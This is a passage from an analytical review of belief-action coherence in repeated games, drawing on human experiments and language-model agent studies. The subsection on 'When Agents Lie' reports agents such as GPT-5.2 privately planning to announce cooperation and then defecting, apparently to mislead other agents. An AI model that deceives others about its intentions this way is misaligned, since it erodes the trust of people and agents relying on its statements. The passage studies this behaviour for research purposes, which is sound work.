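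Aoyagi and colleagues explain the method with a player who thinks the other player always defects, always cooperates or plays grim trigger. In round one, she forecasts cooperation with probability 0.6. Only always defect opens with defection, so she must give it a probability of 0.4. She then defects while the other player cooperates, which rules out always defect, and in round two she forecasts cooperation with probability 0.1. Only an unconditional cooperator would still cooperate after her defection, so her original 0.6 consisted of 0.06 for always cooperate and 0.54 for grim trigger. With the payoffs and continuation probability of the earlier table, grim trigger would have earned her about 1.3 points more than always defecting, so her opening defection did not fit her beliefs.

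The example works only because she defected, and people who cooperate with each other rarely see a history that distinguishes the two strategies. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore grouped people by which of ten strategies they were most likely using, estimated from their moves alone. For each group, they then found the beliefs over the ten strategies that best predicted its members' forecasts. This assumes that people in a group share the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so the test of belief-action coherence depends on dynamic coherence.

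People's forecasts were on average within one percentage point of the actual cooperation rate in the eight-round games and within two points in the open-ended ones. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of an eighth below 60 per cent when they knew it was the last round, and above 95 per cent when the game was open-ended. But they made systematic errors. They underestimated first-round cooperation in the open-ended games by 11 points and overestimated cooperation in round seven of the eight-round games by 9.5 points.

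Forecasts of the other player's move alone were poor predictors of what people did. Among people who thought the other player more likely to defect in round one, 39 per cent cooperated in the open-ended games and 55 per cent in the eight-round games. Their estimated beliefs about strategies explained more of their choices. The table shows some of the larger groups.

| Game | Group's own strategy | Estimated share of people | What the group mostly expected | How well its strategy did, given those beliefs |
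|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds | Grim trigger, but defect from round 7 | 30% | The same (43%), or defection from round 8 (39%) | Best of the ten |
| Eight rounds | Grim trigger, but defect in round 8 | 22% | The same (50%) | 90% of the best payoff |
| Eight rounds | Always defect | 12% | Grim trigger, but defect from round 7 (75%) | Close to the worst |
| Open-ended | Tit-for-tat | 36% | Grim trigger (28%), tit-for-tat (25%) | Almost the best |
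| Open-ended | Always cooperate | 11% | Always cooperate (80%) | Worst of the ten |
| Open-ended | Always defect | 9% | Always defect (100%) | Almost the best |

Most people's strategies were at or near a best response to their group's beliefs, even though those beliefs differed greatly between groups. In the open-ended games, both the people who always defected and those who played tit-for-tat acted sensibly given what they expected.

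This result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because several strategies often tie. If a player is sure that the other plays grim trigger in an open-ended game, then always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the more forgiving versions of the last two are all best responses, because they earn the same. The beliefs of people who always defect are also hard to identify. In the *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi and colleagues repeat the analysis with 16 strategies, and the 75 per cent probability that this group had assigned to late-defecting grim trigger in the eight-round games moves to a strategy that punishes each defection twice. Against a player who always defects, both strategies cooperate once and never again, so that player's forecasts barely distinguish them. The conclusion about the group still holds, because cooperating would have earned more against either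 strategy.

Gill and Rosokha avoided this estimation with their direct questions about a list of strategies, at the risk that the list suggests strategies people had not considered. With a language-model agent, a tester could use the method of Aoyagi and colleagues on a single agent, because the tester can write the revealing histories into the prompt. As a proposal, three separate copies could forecast the partner's next move after these histories:

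- no moves yet, which gives the probability of always defect;
- one round in which the agent defected and the partner cooperated, which separates always cooperate from tit-for-tat and grim trigger;
- that round followed by one in which the agent cooperated and the partner defected, after which tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger does not.

If the agent considers only these four strategies and updates by Bayes' rule, the three forecasts fully determine its beliefs about the strategies. A fourth history would test whether it updates that way.

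### Beliefs read sentence by sentence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied how beliefs and moves develop together while a model reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies, with the prompt described at the beginning. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, closed it, and asked the model a multiple-choice question about either which of the five strategies its opponent was playing or which move it would make. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares these probabilities before any reasoning and after the full trace.

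| Partner | Correct identification, before | Correct identification, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

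Changes in the belief reading predicted later changes in the action reading better than the reverse, for every partner and every time lag. The belief reading also settled earlier. In the median round, it stopped changing after 29 per cent of the trace against a partner that always defected and after 88 per cent against tit-for-tat, while the action reading settled at 98 per cent. This order fits a model that identifies its partner and then chooses a move, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the move. Rereading the history could influence both, with a longer delay for the move.

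Reasoning made play against tit-for-tat worse. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, the correct identification had appeared earlier. In one such round, the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat for about 17 sentences, then reconsidered an old defection of its own and changed to a wrong answer. The percentage shows little without a comparison, because a reading that fluctuates through a long trace may pass through the right answer by chance. A useful comparison would be how often tit-for-tat was temporarily the leading identification in games against other partners.

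The history explains part of the failure. As mutual defections filled the ten-round window, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects. The two are indistinguishable once the window contains only mutual defections. The average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

If a model wrongly believes that its partner always defects, defecting is consistent with that belief. The table gives the probability of the best move against the partner's true strategy, so the low figure of 0.35 for tit-for-tat is not evidence that the model's actions contradict its beliefs. In the rounds where the model identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate.

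The high figures can also be misleading. The model played near-optimally against the random partner, which it rarely recognised, because it tended to defect when in doubt. Its good score against grim trigger probably comes from an early mistake. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, the first defection against grim trigger reduces the expected total from 10 points to 7.3. Defection is then the best move in every later round, so a model that defected early would look almost optimal from then on.

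### Role-playing agents that forecast themselves

A plan for a repeated game also depends on what the agent itself will do later. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour in the trust game. One player, the trustor, receives 10 dollars and decides how much to send to the other. The experimenter triples this amount, and the other player decides how much to give back. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the trustor as invented people with assigned traits such as age, education and personality.

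Mannekote and colleagues first asked each model how a trait affects trust or the amount sent, for example which age group would send most. They then had the model role-play 50 of the characters. They compared the predicted order of the groups with the order in its play using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Including the game's full rules in the belief question did not make the predictions more consistent with the play.

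In a further experiment, they added beliefs to the role-playing prompt. These were either the model's own earlier answers (self-conditioning) or slightly or strongly altered versions of them (imposed priors). The table shows how well the model's actions followed the beliefs in each condition.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
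| The model's own | below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Llama models followed their own stated beliefs much better when the prompt repeated them, but no model reliably followed beliefs that the experimenters had changed. The numbers are rough because each is a median over a few traits, and a trait with two groups, such as being a US citizen or not, can only give 1 or −1.

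Mannekote and colleagues also had the models forecast how much a single character would send in each of six rounds to a partner that returned a fixed 1, 3 or 5 dollars whenever it had the money. The forecast error mostly grew the further ahead the round was, though Llama 3.1 8B was an exception with the two more generous partners. All three models are old and answered without extended reasoning, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might do better.

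None of this tests whether the moves are best responses, because the forecasts concern what a character will do, and a character may be generous at its own expense. But an agent that misjudges its own later moves can also misjudge a plan. For example, cooperating now to preserve cooperation benefits the agent only if it will keep cooperating.

### From a mismatch to a charge of incoherence

Suppose a tester has an agent's stated beliefs about its partner's strategies, works out the best response, and sees the agent do something else. To conclude that the agent is incoherent, the tester has to assume four more things:

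- the agent is trying to maximise the points in the prompt;
- the belief it stated is the belief it acted on;
- it expects the game to last as long as the tester assumes;
- the mismatch is more than random variation in its choices.

Each of these can fail while the agent's beliefs and actions fit together perfectly well.

### Points and goals

In the open-ended games of Aoyagi and colleagues, the people who always cooperated chose the worst of the ten strategies for their own earnings. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that caring about the other player could explain this. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 12 points and the other player loses 29, so someone who values the other's points at more than 0.41 times their own does better to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator in every round. These people may have understood what they wanted and acted on it.

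If testers may assign goals after seeing the move, however, no move can count as incoherent, so they need evidence about goals from other choices. They could offer the agent a choice between 3 points for each player and 5 for itself with none for the other player, who has no move to make. The agent's beliefs about the other player are then irrelevant, and an agent that takes the equal split values the other player's points at least two thirds as much as its own.

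Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, inferred goals from choices in a different setting, where gpt-oss-20b had to find a key and then a door on a small grid. They fitted a value for each position to the model's moves, then calculated how much of this value the model lost by not choosing the best move given the beliefs read from its activations. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, though the beliefs became less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to the model's beliefs and inferred goals. However, the inferred goals are a weak standard, since they predicted only 45 per cent of moves in new cases even after reasoning. In a repeated dilemma, the method would also have to distinguish a liking for cooperation from a fear of punishment, which produce the same moves against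 many partners.

### The belief behind the move

A model's stated belief can misreport the belief that guided its move. Sobotka and colleagues' probes were mostly more accurate than their models' own answers, and a model that acts on the more accurate estimate will look inconsistent with its stated answer. A reasoning trace can also be incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues translated activations into the words the model was inclined to produce. In 74 per cent of rounds, words about exploitation were among the top candidates somewhere in the trace but never appeared in its text. This criterion is easy to meet in a trace with hundreds of words, but the model may still have weighed considerations that a tester would not find by reading the trace.

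Against tit-for-tat, the model's belief often kept changing until shortly before it moved, so a forecast taken before it reasoned would also have been a poor guide.

The question about beliefs and the question about actions must also concern the same opponent. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares stated beliefs with actions in card and board games. Its prompt for beliefs tells the model to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, while its prompt for actions does not describe the opponent. If the model expects a fallible opponent when it acts, it may choose a move that does not fit its stated belief without being inconsistent.

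### How long the agent expects to play

The threshold of m = 0.2 depends on the 75 per cent chance of another round. With other chances, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when m is at or above the following values.

| Chance of another round | Lowest m |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.06 |

An agent with m = 0.3 should cooperate when the chance of another round is 75 per cent and defect when it is 60, so a fairly small misunderstanding about the length of the game reverses the best response. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, people with the same forecast behaved differently depending on whether the game had a known end.

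A language-model agent may also have good reason to doubt its prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told their model that each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, but every game lasted 30 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number. If the stated chance were correct, only about one game in 900 would reach round 20. A model that noticed this might conclude that the game is likely to go on much longer, which favours cooperation, or that somebody is about to stop it, which favours defection. A tester can ask a separate copy of the model how many more rounds it expects and use that answer in the calculation.

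### Noise and the size of the loss

Players do not always best respond to their beliefs. In the experiments on simpler games that Aoyagi and colleagues review, people chose a best response to their own stated beliefs in about 50 to 89 per cent of cases, and generally did so more often when they could repeat the game and see the results. Language models usually sample their answers at random from a distribution, so the same agent with the same belief may cooperate in one run of the game and defect in the next.

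If an agent is coherent apart from noise, it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose its odds of choosing grim trigger over always defecting are e^d, where d is the number of points by which grim trigger is better. At m = 0.3 the difference between the plans is half a point, and the agent picks the worse one 38 per cent of the time. At m = 0.9 the difference is 3.5 points, and it picks the worse one 3 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores its beliefs would make the larger mistake as often as the smaller one. Counting mismatches gives both mistakes equal weight, so a tester should also report the points lost.

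Agreement can also be accidental. In *Instrumenting Failure*, a random move is a best response 50 per cent of the time in a small poker game and 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice. When the models' moves depended on the state of the game at all, a Qwen model's moves agreed with its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and a Mistral model's 17 points more often. An OLMo model was 4 points below chance.

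### Changing the belief instead of measuring it

A tester can rely less on these assumptions by giving the agent a belief and varying it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* describes a similar experiment, in which the prompt supplies favourable beliefs and a specific cooperative plan to test whether the model can carry out the plan. Because the prompt contains the plan, a model could succeed by following instructions.

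Another proposal is to leave out the plan and use the two beliefs compared at the start of this section. In both prompts, 30 per cent of possible partners always defect. The rest play grim trigger in the first prompt and always cooperate in the second. Both prompts imply a 0.7 chance that the partner cooperates in the first round, and the payoffs, the chance of another round and the instructions are also the same. An agent that acts on beliefs about strategies should cooperate much more often with the first prompt than with the second. A very kind agent would cooperate with both, and an agent that considers only the current round would defect with both. Random variation would reduce the difference between the two cooperation rates, but it should not create one over a few hundred copies.

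## Groups of agents, messages and common knowledge

An agent with two partners has to consider what they expect of each other, a question that does not arise in a two-player game. It may also have to judge whether its partners will act alike, and whether they too have received a message it has read.

### Counting beliefs in a group

Suppose a tester writes every belief as a single number, such as the probability that a particular player will cooperate. In a group of N players, each forecasts the moves of the N − 1 others, which makes N(N − 1) first-order beliefs. A second-order belief is about another player's forecast, for example Ann's belief about Bob's forecast of Carl's move. Bob's forecast may also be of Ann's move, but not of his own, because the hierarchy leaves out beliefs about one's own move. Each further order multiplies the count by N − 1, so order r has N(N − 1)ʳ beliefs.

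| Players | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |

*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) gives the formula N(N − 1)ʳ⁻¹ for players who bet on a coin toss. It has one fewer factor of N − 1 because first-order beliefs in this game are about the coin, not about other players.

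One number per chain is enough only under a strong simplification. In the model of Casaburi and colleagues, a player can be unsure how the coin will land but is certain of what every other player believes about it and about each other's beliefs, so each higher-order belief is a single point instead of a distribution. In one of their examples, a player who puts the chance of heads at 0.8 sells part of her data to another player, who then puts it at 0.65. The buyer is certain that the seller's estimate is also 0.65. The seller knows about his mistake, and it gives her an advantage over him.

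Single points can therefore represent false beliefs about others, but not uncertain ones, such as an agent's belief that its partner's forecast could be either 0.8 or 0.2. They also make learning about others difficult, because Bayes' rule cannot revise a belief held with certainty.

Without the simplification, the amount of numbers needed for even a first-order belief grows quickly with the number of partners. Four partners can cooperate or defect in 16 combinations, so a full first-order belief takes 15 numbers instead of four. From the second order on, no finite list of numbers is enough, as with two players.

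### Partners who act alike

The extra first-order numbers can change the best move. Suppose three players can each contribute 2 points to a shared project. If enough of them contribute, each player gets 6 points, whether or not they contributed. Nobody gets their contribution back. One agent thinks each of the other two will contribute with probability 0.5.

The agent's payment makes a difference only if it brings the number of payers up to the number required. That happens when both of the others pay if the project needs all three, or when exactly one of them pays if it needs two. The table shows the agent's expected gain from paying, first if the others choose independently and then if they always make the same choice.

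| Payers needed | Others choose independently | Others always act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.25 × 6 − 2 = −0.5 | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = +1 |
| Two | 0.5 × 6 − 2 = +1 | 0 × 6 − 2 = −2 |

The best response reverses in both rows, although the forecast for each partner stays at 0.5. In the public goods game that Teo used, it could not reverse in a single round, because each token returned the same amount whatever the others gave. But repetition can create a threshold if each partner may be the type that contributes only as long as everyone else has. Cooperation can then last beyond the first round only if both partners are of this type, so the agent needs the probability that both are.

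Language-model agents have a particular reason to expect their partners to act alike. In the experiment by Sohail and colleagues, agents running the same model under the same prompt hardly differed from one another. If an agent knows that its two partners run the same model, but doesn't know which model, seeing the first cooperate should therefore make it more confident that the second will too. A tester can check this by asking the agent for the probability of each of the four combinations of the partners' moves. Nash equilibrium instead assumes that players choose independently, and with three or more players it also requires any two of them to hold the same beliefs about what the third will do.

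### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which players can reach any finite number of these levels of knowledge and still act as if the fact were not even mutual knowledge.

In a slightly simplified version, Ann and Bob each decide whether to join a venture. A player who stays out gets 0 points. If conditions are good and both join, each gets 2 points, but anyone who joins alone or in bad conditions loses 3. Conditions are good with probability 0.5, and only Ann learns directly whether they are. If they are good, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the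 exchange ends when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to join.

1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad and she stays out.
2. If Bob has received nothing, conditions are bad with probability 0.99, so he stays out as well.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message or Bob's confirmation failed to arrive. The first is slightly more likely, at 0.5025, because Bob's confirmation could fail only if her message had arrived. In that case Bob stays out, so joining would earn Ann at most 2 × 0.4975 − 3 × 0.5025, or about −0.5 points. She stays out.
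4. If Bob's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he faces the same odds about Ann, who stays out if his confirmation failed. So he stays out.

The fourth step repeats for every higher number of messages. When conditions are good, the computers send 100 messages on average. Both players then nearly always know that conditions are good, but neither ever joins. If good conditions were common knowledge, both joining would be an equilibrium that gives each player 2 points.

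Each message adds one step of reasoning to the argument. A player who thinks only a few steps ahead would join after a handful of confirmations, and would do well with a partner who did the same. If a language model joins after ten confirmations, it may have stopped reasoning early or may expect that its partner did.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a weaker standard than common knowledge, called common p-belief, in the same year. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. Suppose one announcement replaces the long exchange. It goes out only in good conditions and reaches each player independently with probability 0.9. A player who receives it knows that conditions are good and is 90 per cent sure that the other player received it too. When both have received it, good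 conditions are common 0.9-belief. If each plans to join on receiving it, joining earns 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5 points on average. One fairly unreliable announcement can therefore get both players to join when a hundred reliable confirmations cannot, because it leaves each player much more confident that the other will join.

### What a shared prompt establishes

A tester who sends the same rules to five language-model agents knows that all five have them, but each agent sees only its own prompt. If the prompt just lists the payoffs, the agent has to guess whether the others have the same list. Adding that all players have received these rules gives each agent one level of belief about what the others know. The prompt can cover every level at once by stating that all players are reading this same text, including this statement, because anyone who believes the statement also believes that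 the others have read it.

The agent cannot check such a sentence. If every agent that reads it gives it a 0.9 chance of being true, and it is true, then the rules are only common 0.9-belief. This is enough for many games, including the venture above. But an agent that suspects a test, or has noticed a false statement elsewhere in its prompt, may trust the sentence much less and expect other agents to do the same. Researchers can also assume that agents have common knowledge of something the prompts never mentioned, as happened with the 15-round limit described at the beginning.

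A public message sent during the game may not remain common knowledge. By round twelve, an agent that sees only the last ten rounds can no longer see an announcement from round one. Even an agent that can still see it may not know whether the others can.

A tester could use the venture to check whether a model tracks who knows what. All copies of the model would learn that conditions are good. The first group would learn nothing else, the second would learn that the partner knows too, and the third would get the sentence about everyone reading the same text. A fourth group would learn that the partner has not been told, to check whether the model responds to the content of the extra sentence or merely to its presence. Separate copies would estimate how likely the partner is to know, and how likely the partner thinks it is that the agent knows. A model that tracks knowledge should join more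 often in the third group than in the first, and hardly ever in the fourth.

### Global games and the use of history

Economists also study games in which players lack common knowledge from the outset. In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player gets slightly different private information about the payoffs, so none can be sure what the others have seen. Usually, each player joins if its private information is favourable enough. A global game often has only one equilibrium, even when the same game with common knowledge of the payoffs would have several.

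In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a game of this family to test whether language models reason about others or extend patterns from the past. Fifty agents each had a fixed private value θ between 0 and 49. In each of six rounds, they saw a price p and decided whether to join a project. Joining paid θ + βN − p, where N was the number who joined, and staying out paid 0. The private values were independent of one another, whereas players in a standard global game receive noisy signals about the same quantity.

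In equilibrium, an agent joins if its value is at or above a cutoff, and an agent exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by joining. If its value is θ*, it expects 50 − θ* participants including itself, so θ* + β(50 − θ*) = p, which gives

θ* = (p − 50β)/(1 − β).

With β = 0.25 and a price of 27.49, the cutoff is just under 20 and about 30 of the 50 agents join. The formula does not include past prices, so agents who all reason this way should respond to a price of 27.49 in the same way whether prices have been rising, falling or moving erratically.

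Liu and colleagues presented the same six prices in four orders, with β at 0.25 (weak interdependence) or 0.75 (strong). The table shows the gap, in participants, between GPT-5's answers and equilibrium turnout. The paper describes the measure as using actual turnout, but its values match the regressions on individual forecasts, so it is best read as the error in the agents' first-order beliefs.

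| Order of prices | Weak, no history shown | Weak, three rounds shown | Strong, three rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Jumping from the middle outwards | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Jumping from the extremes inwards | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 mostly extrapolates, because history helped most when prices followed a trend. The evidence for this is mixed, since history also helped a great deal when prices jumped outwards, with no trend to follow. A bigger problem is that the errors in the first column range from 6.2 to 17.2. The agents in that column have no history and cannot know the order of the prices, so their errors should be about equal. Something other than visible history must have differed between the conditions.

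Past turnout is irrelevant only to an agent that is sure the others will play the equilibrium. An agent that doubts this can learn from past turnout how the others actually behave, which is also reasoning about others, so using history is not in itself a mistake. The results without history are better evidence of limited strategic reasoning. In a separate baseline with single prices, the error was 6.7 under weak interdependence and 14.0 under strong. Each step up in price should have cut turnout by ten, but under strong interdependence GPT-5's forecasts fell by only about four. Qwen3-Plus, the other model tested, was generally less accurate.

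A cleaner test of extrapolation would give separate copies the same past rounds in different orders, followed by the same new price. Any systematic difference between the copies would then come from the order alone.

### Plans, announcements and trust

Players can also try to change each other's beliefs by talking. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions privately. After seeing the results, each agent rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5, and these ratings appeared in its next planning prompt.

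One of the games is a five-player dilemma in which diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 points whatever the others order. The table shows the results for groups in which all five agents ran the same model.

| Model | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average trust | Average payoff |
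|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.58 | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 1.07 | 2.99 |

When agents broke their word in this game, they had nearly always planned to in private. GPT-5.2 planned to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, which looks like an attempt to make the others expect cooperation. Llama 4 Maverick announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and it is hard to see what a selfish agent would gain by making others expect it to defect. The results depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where rewards depended on the lowest effort in the group. In a game where one player has to volunteer for the others' benefit, GPT-5.2's plans predicted only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements.

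The plans are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. The planning prompt has the agent state its intended action and its announcement separately, which may suggest to it that the two can differ. Later prompts repeat the plan, so the agent may follow it partly because it has just read it again. Shi and colleagues treat the plans as self-reports.

The trust ratings do not measure expected cooperation. Llama agents almost always cooperated, yet gave each other ratings close to 1. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played together, every agent ordered the expensive dish throughout, but ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 as the agents began to announce this honestly. The scale mixes cooperation and honesty, since 1 means that a player "will definitely defect/lie" and 5 means that the player reliably follows through.

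A lie can influence only those who might believe it. For ten rounds, GPT-5.2 kept announcing that it would order the cheap dish, even though the agents it was addressing gave GPT-5.2 the lowest ratings. It may have misjudged what they believed, or it may have kept lying because announcements carried no penalty. To tell which, a tester would have to ask for its second-order belief, meaning what it thought the listeners believed, and Shi and colleagues did not ask for this. In a proposed extension, one copy of the speaker would estimate the probability that listeners will assign to the speaker ordering the cheap dish after the planned announcement. Another copy would estimate the same probability after the opposite announcement. If the two estimates are the same, the speaker does not expect the lie to change anyone's mind. Copies of the listeners would state their actual forecasts, which would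 show whether the speaker was right.

The listeners' forecasts would also help explain what happened in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other two models do not. But the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in only about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude, and its orders matched the others' announcements only about half the time. Llama may have believed some of the announcements, or it may have been willing to cooperate regardless of what it believed.

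### When the public record is false

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, altered the messages themselves. Their agents played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. Choosing Hare always earned 2 points, while choosing Stag earned 4 if enough players chose it and 0 otherwise. The agents chose in turn and saw all earlier reports. For some agents, a program reversed the choice after they made it and had the same model write a new justification to match. The other agents saw the reversed choice, which also counted toward the score. No agent learned how many agents this affected, or which ones.

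The experiment used DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with one model per group. In the main setting, at least three of the five agents had to choose Stag. When one agent's choices were reversed, the public choices met this threshold in 97 per cent of rounds, as the original choices would have. When four agents' choices were reversed, the public choices met it in only 12 per cent of rounds, although the original choices would have met it in 78 per cent.

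Most of this collapse follows arithmetically from the reversals. If all five agents choose Stag and the program reverses four of them, only one Stag remains. The unaffected agents earned 1.44 points on average, less than they would have earned by always choosing Hare. They would have averaged 3.03 if the original choices had counted.

Later agents had already seen false reports, so the 78 per cent does not show how the agents would have played with an accurate record. The reversed agents may have adapted as well, because from the second round on they could see reports under their own names that they had not made. An agent that worked out what was happening could choose Hare so that Stag would be carried out, which would lower the original success rate but help the group. In that case, only some of the players would have reason to know that the public record was unreliable.

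The unaffected agents did respond to what they saw. Their probability of choosing Stag was 0.50 higher when all the earlier reports were Stag than when none were (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.58). This is a correlation, and the agents did not state what they expected the others to do. Liu, Dalton and colleagues also compared the agents' choices with three simple rules that estimate the chance of Stag from the visible reports and then apply a cutoff. The rules matched 83 to 85 per cent of the choices, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many a rule of always playing Stag would have matched.

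The cutoff in these rules assumes that the other players choose independently. With five players and a threshold of three, Stag is then the better choice if each of the others chooses it with a probability of at least about 0.39. If an agent expects the other four to act alike, the cutoff is 0.5. Such an agent could forecast 0.45, choose Hare for a good reason, and still be counted as a mismatch. Agents have grounds for expecting the others to act alike when the whole group is made up of a single model.

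The program changed the record and the outcome together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of false beliefs. Liu, Dalton and colleagues propose a condition in which the other agents see the reversed report but the original choice still counts. A tester could add the opposite condition, with an accurate record and reversed outcomes, and ask copies of the unaffected agents for their forecasts in both conditions. If the forecasts followed the false reports in the first condition, that would show that the reports had changed the agents' beliefs as well as their choices.

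## The common-prior assumption and where it fails

Two agents can disagree about a partner because they have seen different things, or because they would judge the same evidence differently. Economists usually allow only the first kind of disagreement. Under the common-prior assumption, all players start from a single probability distribution over everything they are unsure of, including one another's types, and each updates it on private information using Bayes' rule. The assumption goes back to Harsanyi's work on types, and well-known results about belief and equilibrium depend on it.

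### An odds test

Suppose an agent and its partner can each be of type 1 or type 2, and each knows only its own type. A common prior would assign a probability to each of the four pairs of types. Let μ₁₂ be the probability that the agent is type 1 and the partner type 2, and so on. A type-1 agent's odds that its partner is type 1 rather than type 2 are then μ₁₁/μ₁₂. Going around the four pairs and changing one player's type at each step gives

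(μ₁₁/μ₁₂) × (μ₁₂/μ₂₂) × (μ₂₂/μ₂₁) × (μ₂₁/μ₁₁) = 1.

The first and third ratios are the agent's odds, and the other two are the partner's. Under any common prior, the terms cancel and the product of the four ratios is 1. Conversely, if the product is 1 and every type gives positive probability to each of the other player's types, a common prior exists. The product equals the agent's two odds that the types match, multiplied together, divided by the product of the partner's two odds of a match.

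If both players assign probability 0.8 to the other sharing their type, the ratios are 4, 1/4, 4 and 1/4, and their product is 1. The common prior puts 0.4 on each matching pair and 0.1 on each mismatched pair. If the agent assigns 0.8 but the partner assigns 0.5, the ratios are 4, 1, 4 and 1. Their product is 16, so no single distribution yields both players' beliefs.

Both players in this last case can still have coherent hierarchies, update by Bayes' rule and choose best responses. The types A1, A2, B1 and B2 that illustrated belief hierarchies earlier also have coherent hierarchies by construction, but the product of their odds is 1 × 1/4 × 9 × 1/4, or 9/16, so they have no common prior. A tester can check an agent's coherence by examining that agent alone, but needs both agents' beliefs to check for a common prior.

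### What follows from a common prior

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is 0.8. Her probability is then 0.8 in every case consistent with what is common knowledge, so the average over those cases is also 0.8. If Bob's probability is commonly known to be 0.5, the same reasoning gives an average of 0.5. With a shared prior, both averages equal the probability of the event given what is common knowledge, so they can't differ.

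Two people with the same prior can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann assigns probability 1/2 to the event that it is either the 1 or the 4, and Bob assigns 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the two probabilities are not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the card may be the 3. In that case Ann would think that Bob might have seen the 4 and be certain of the event.

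*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the proof also needs unstated assumptions, for instance that it is common knowledge among the players which prior they share and that each of them updates it by conditioning. Two language-model agents would rarely know this about each other, and the updating errors that Sobotka and colleagues measured give each agent reason to doubt that the other updates this way. They could therefore share a prior and still disagree openly.

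*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a second result, deriving correlated equilibrium from rationality and a common prior. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a combination of actions and shows each player only its own part, and no player can gain by doing something else. In one of Aumann's examples, two players can each yield or insist. Each gets 6 points if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7.

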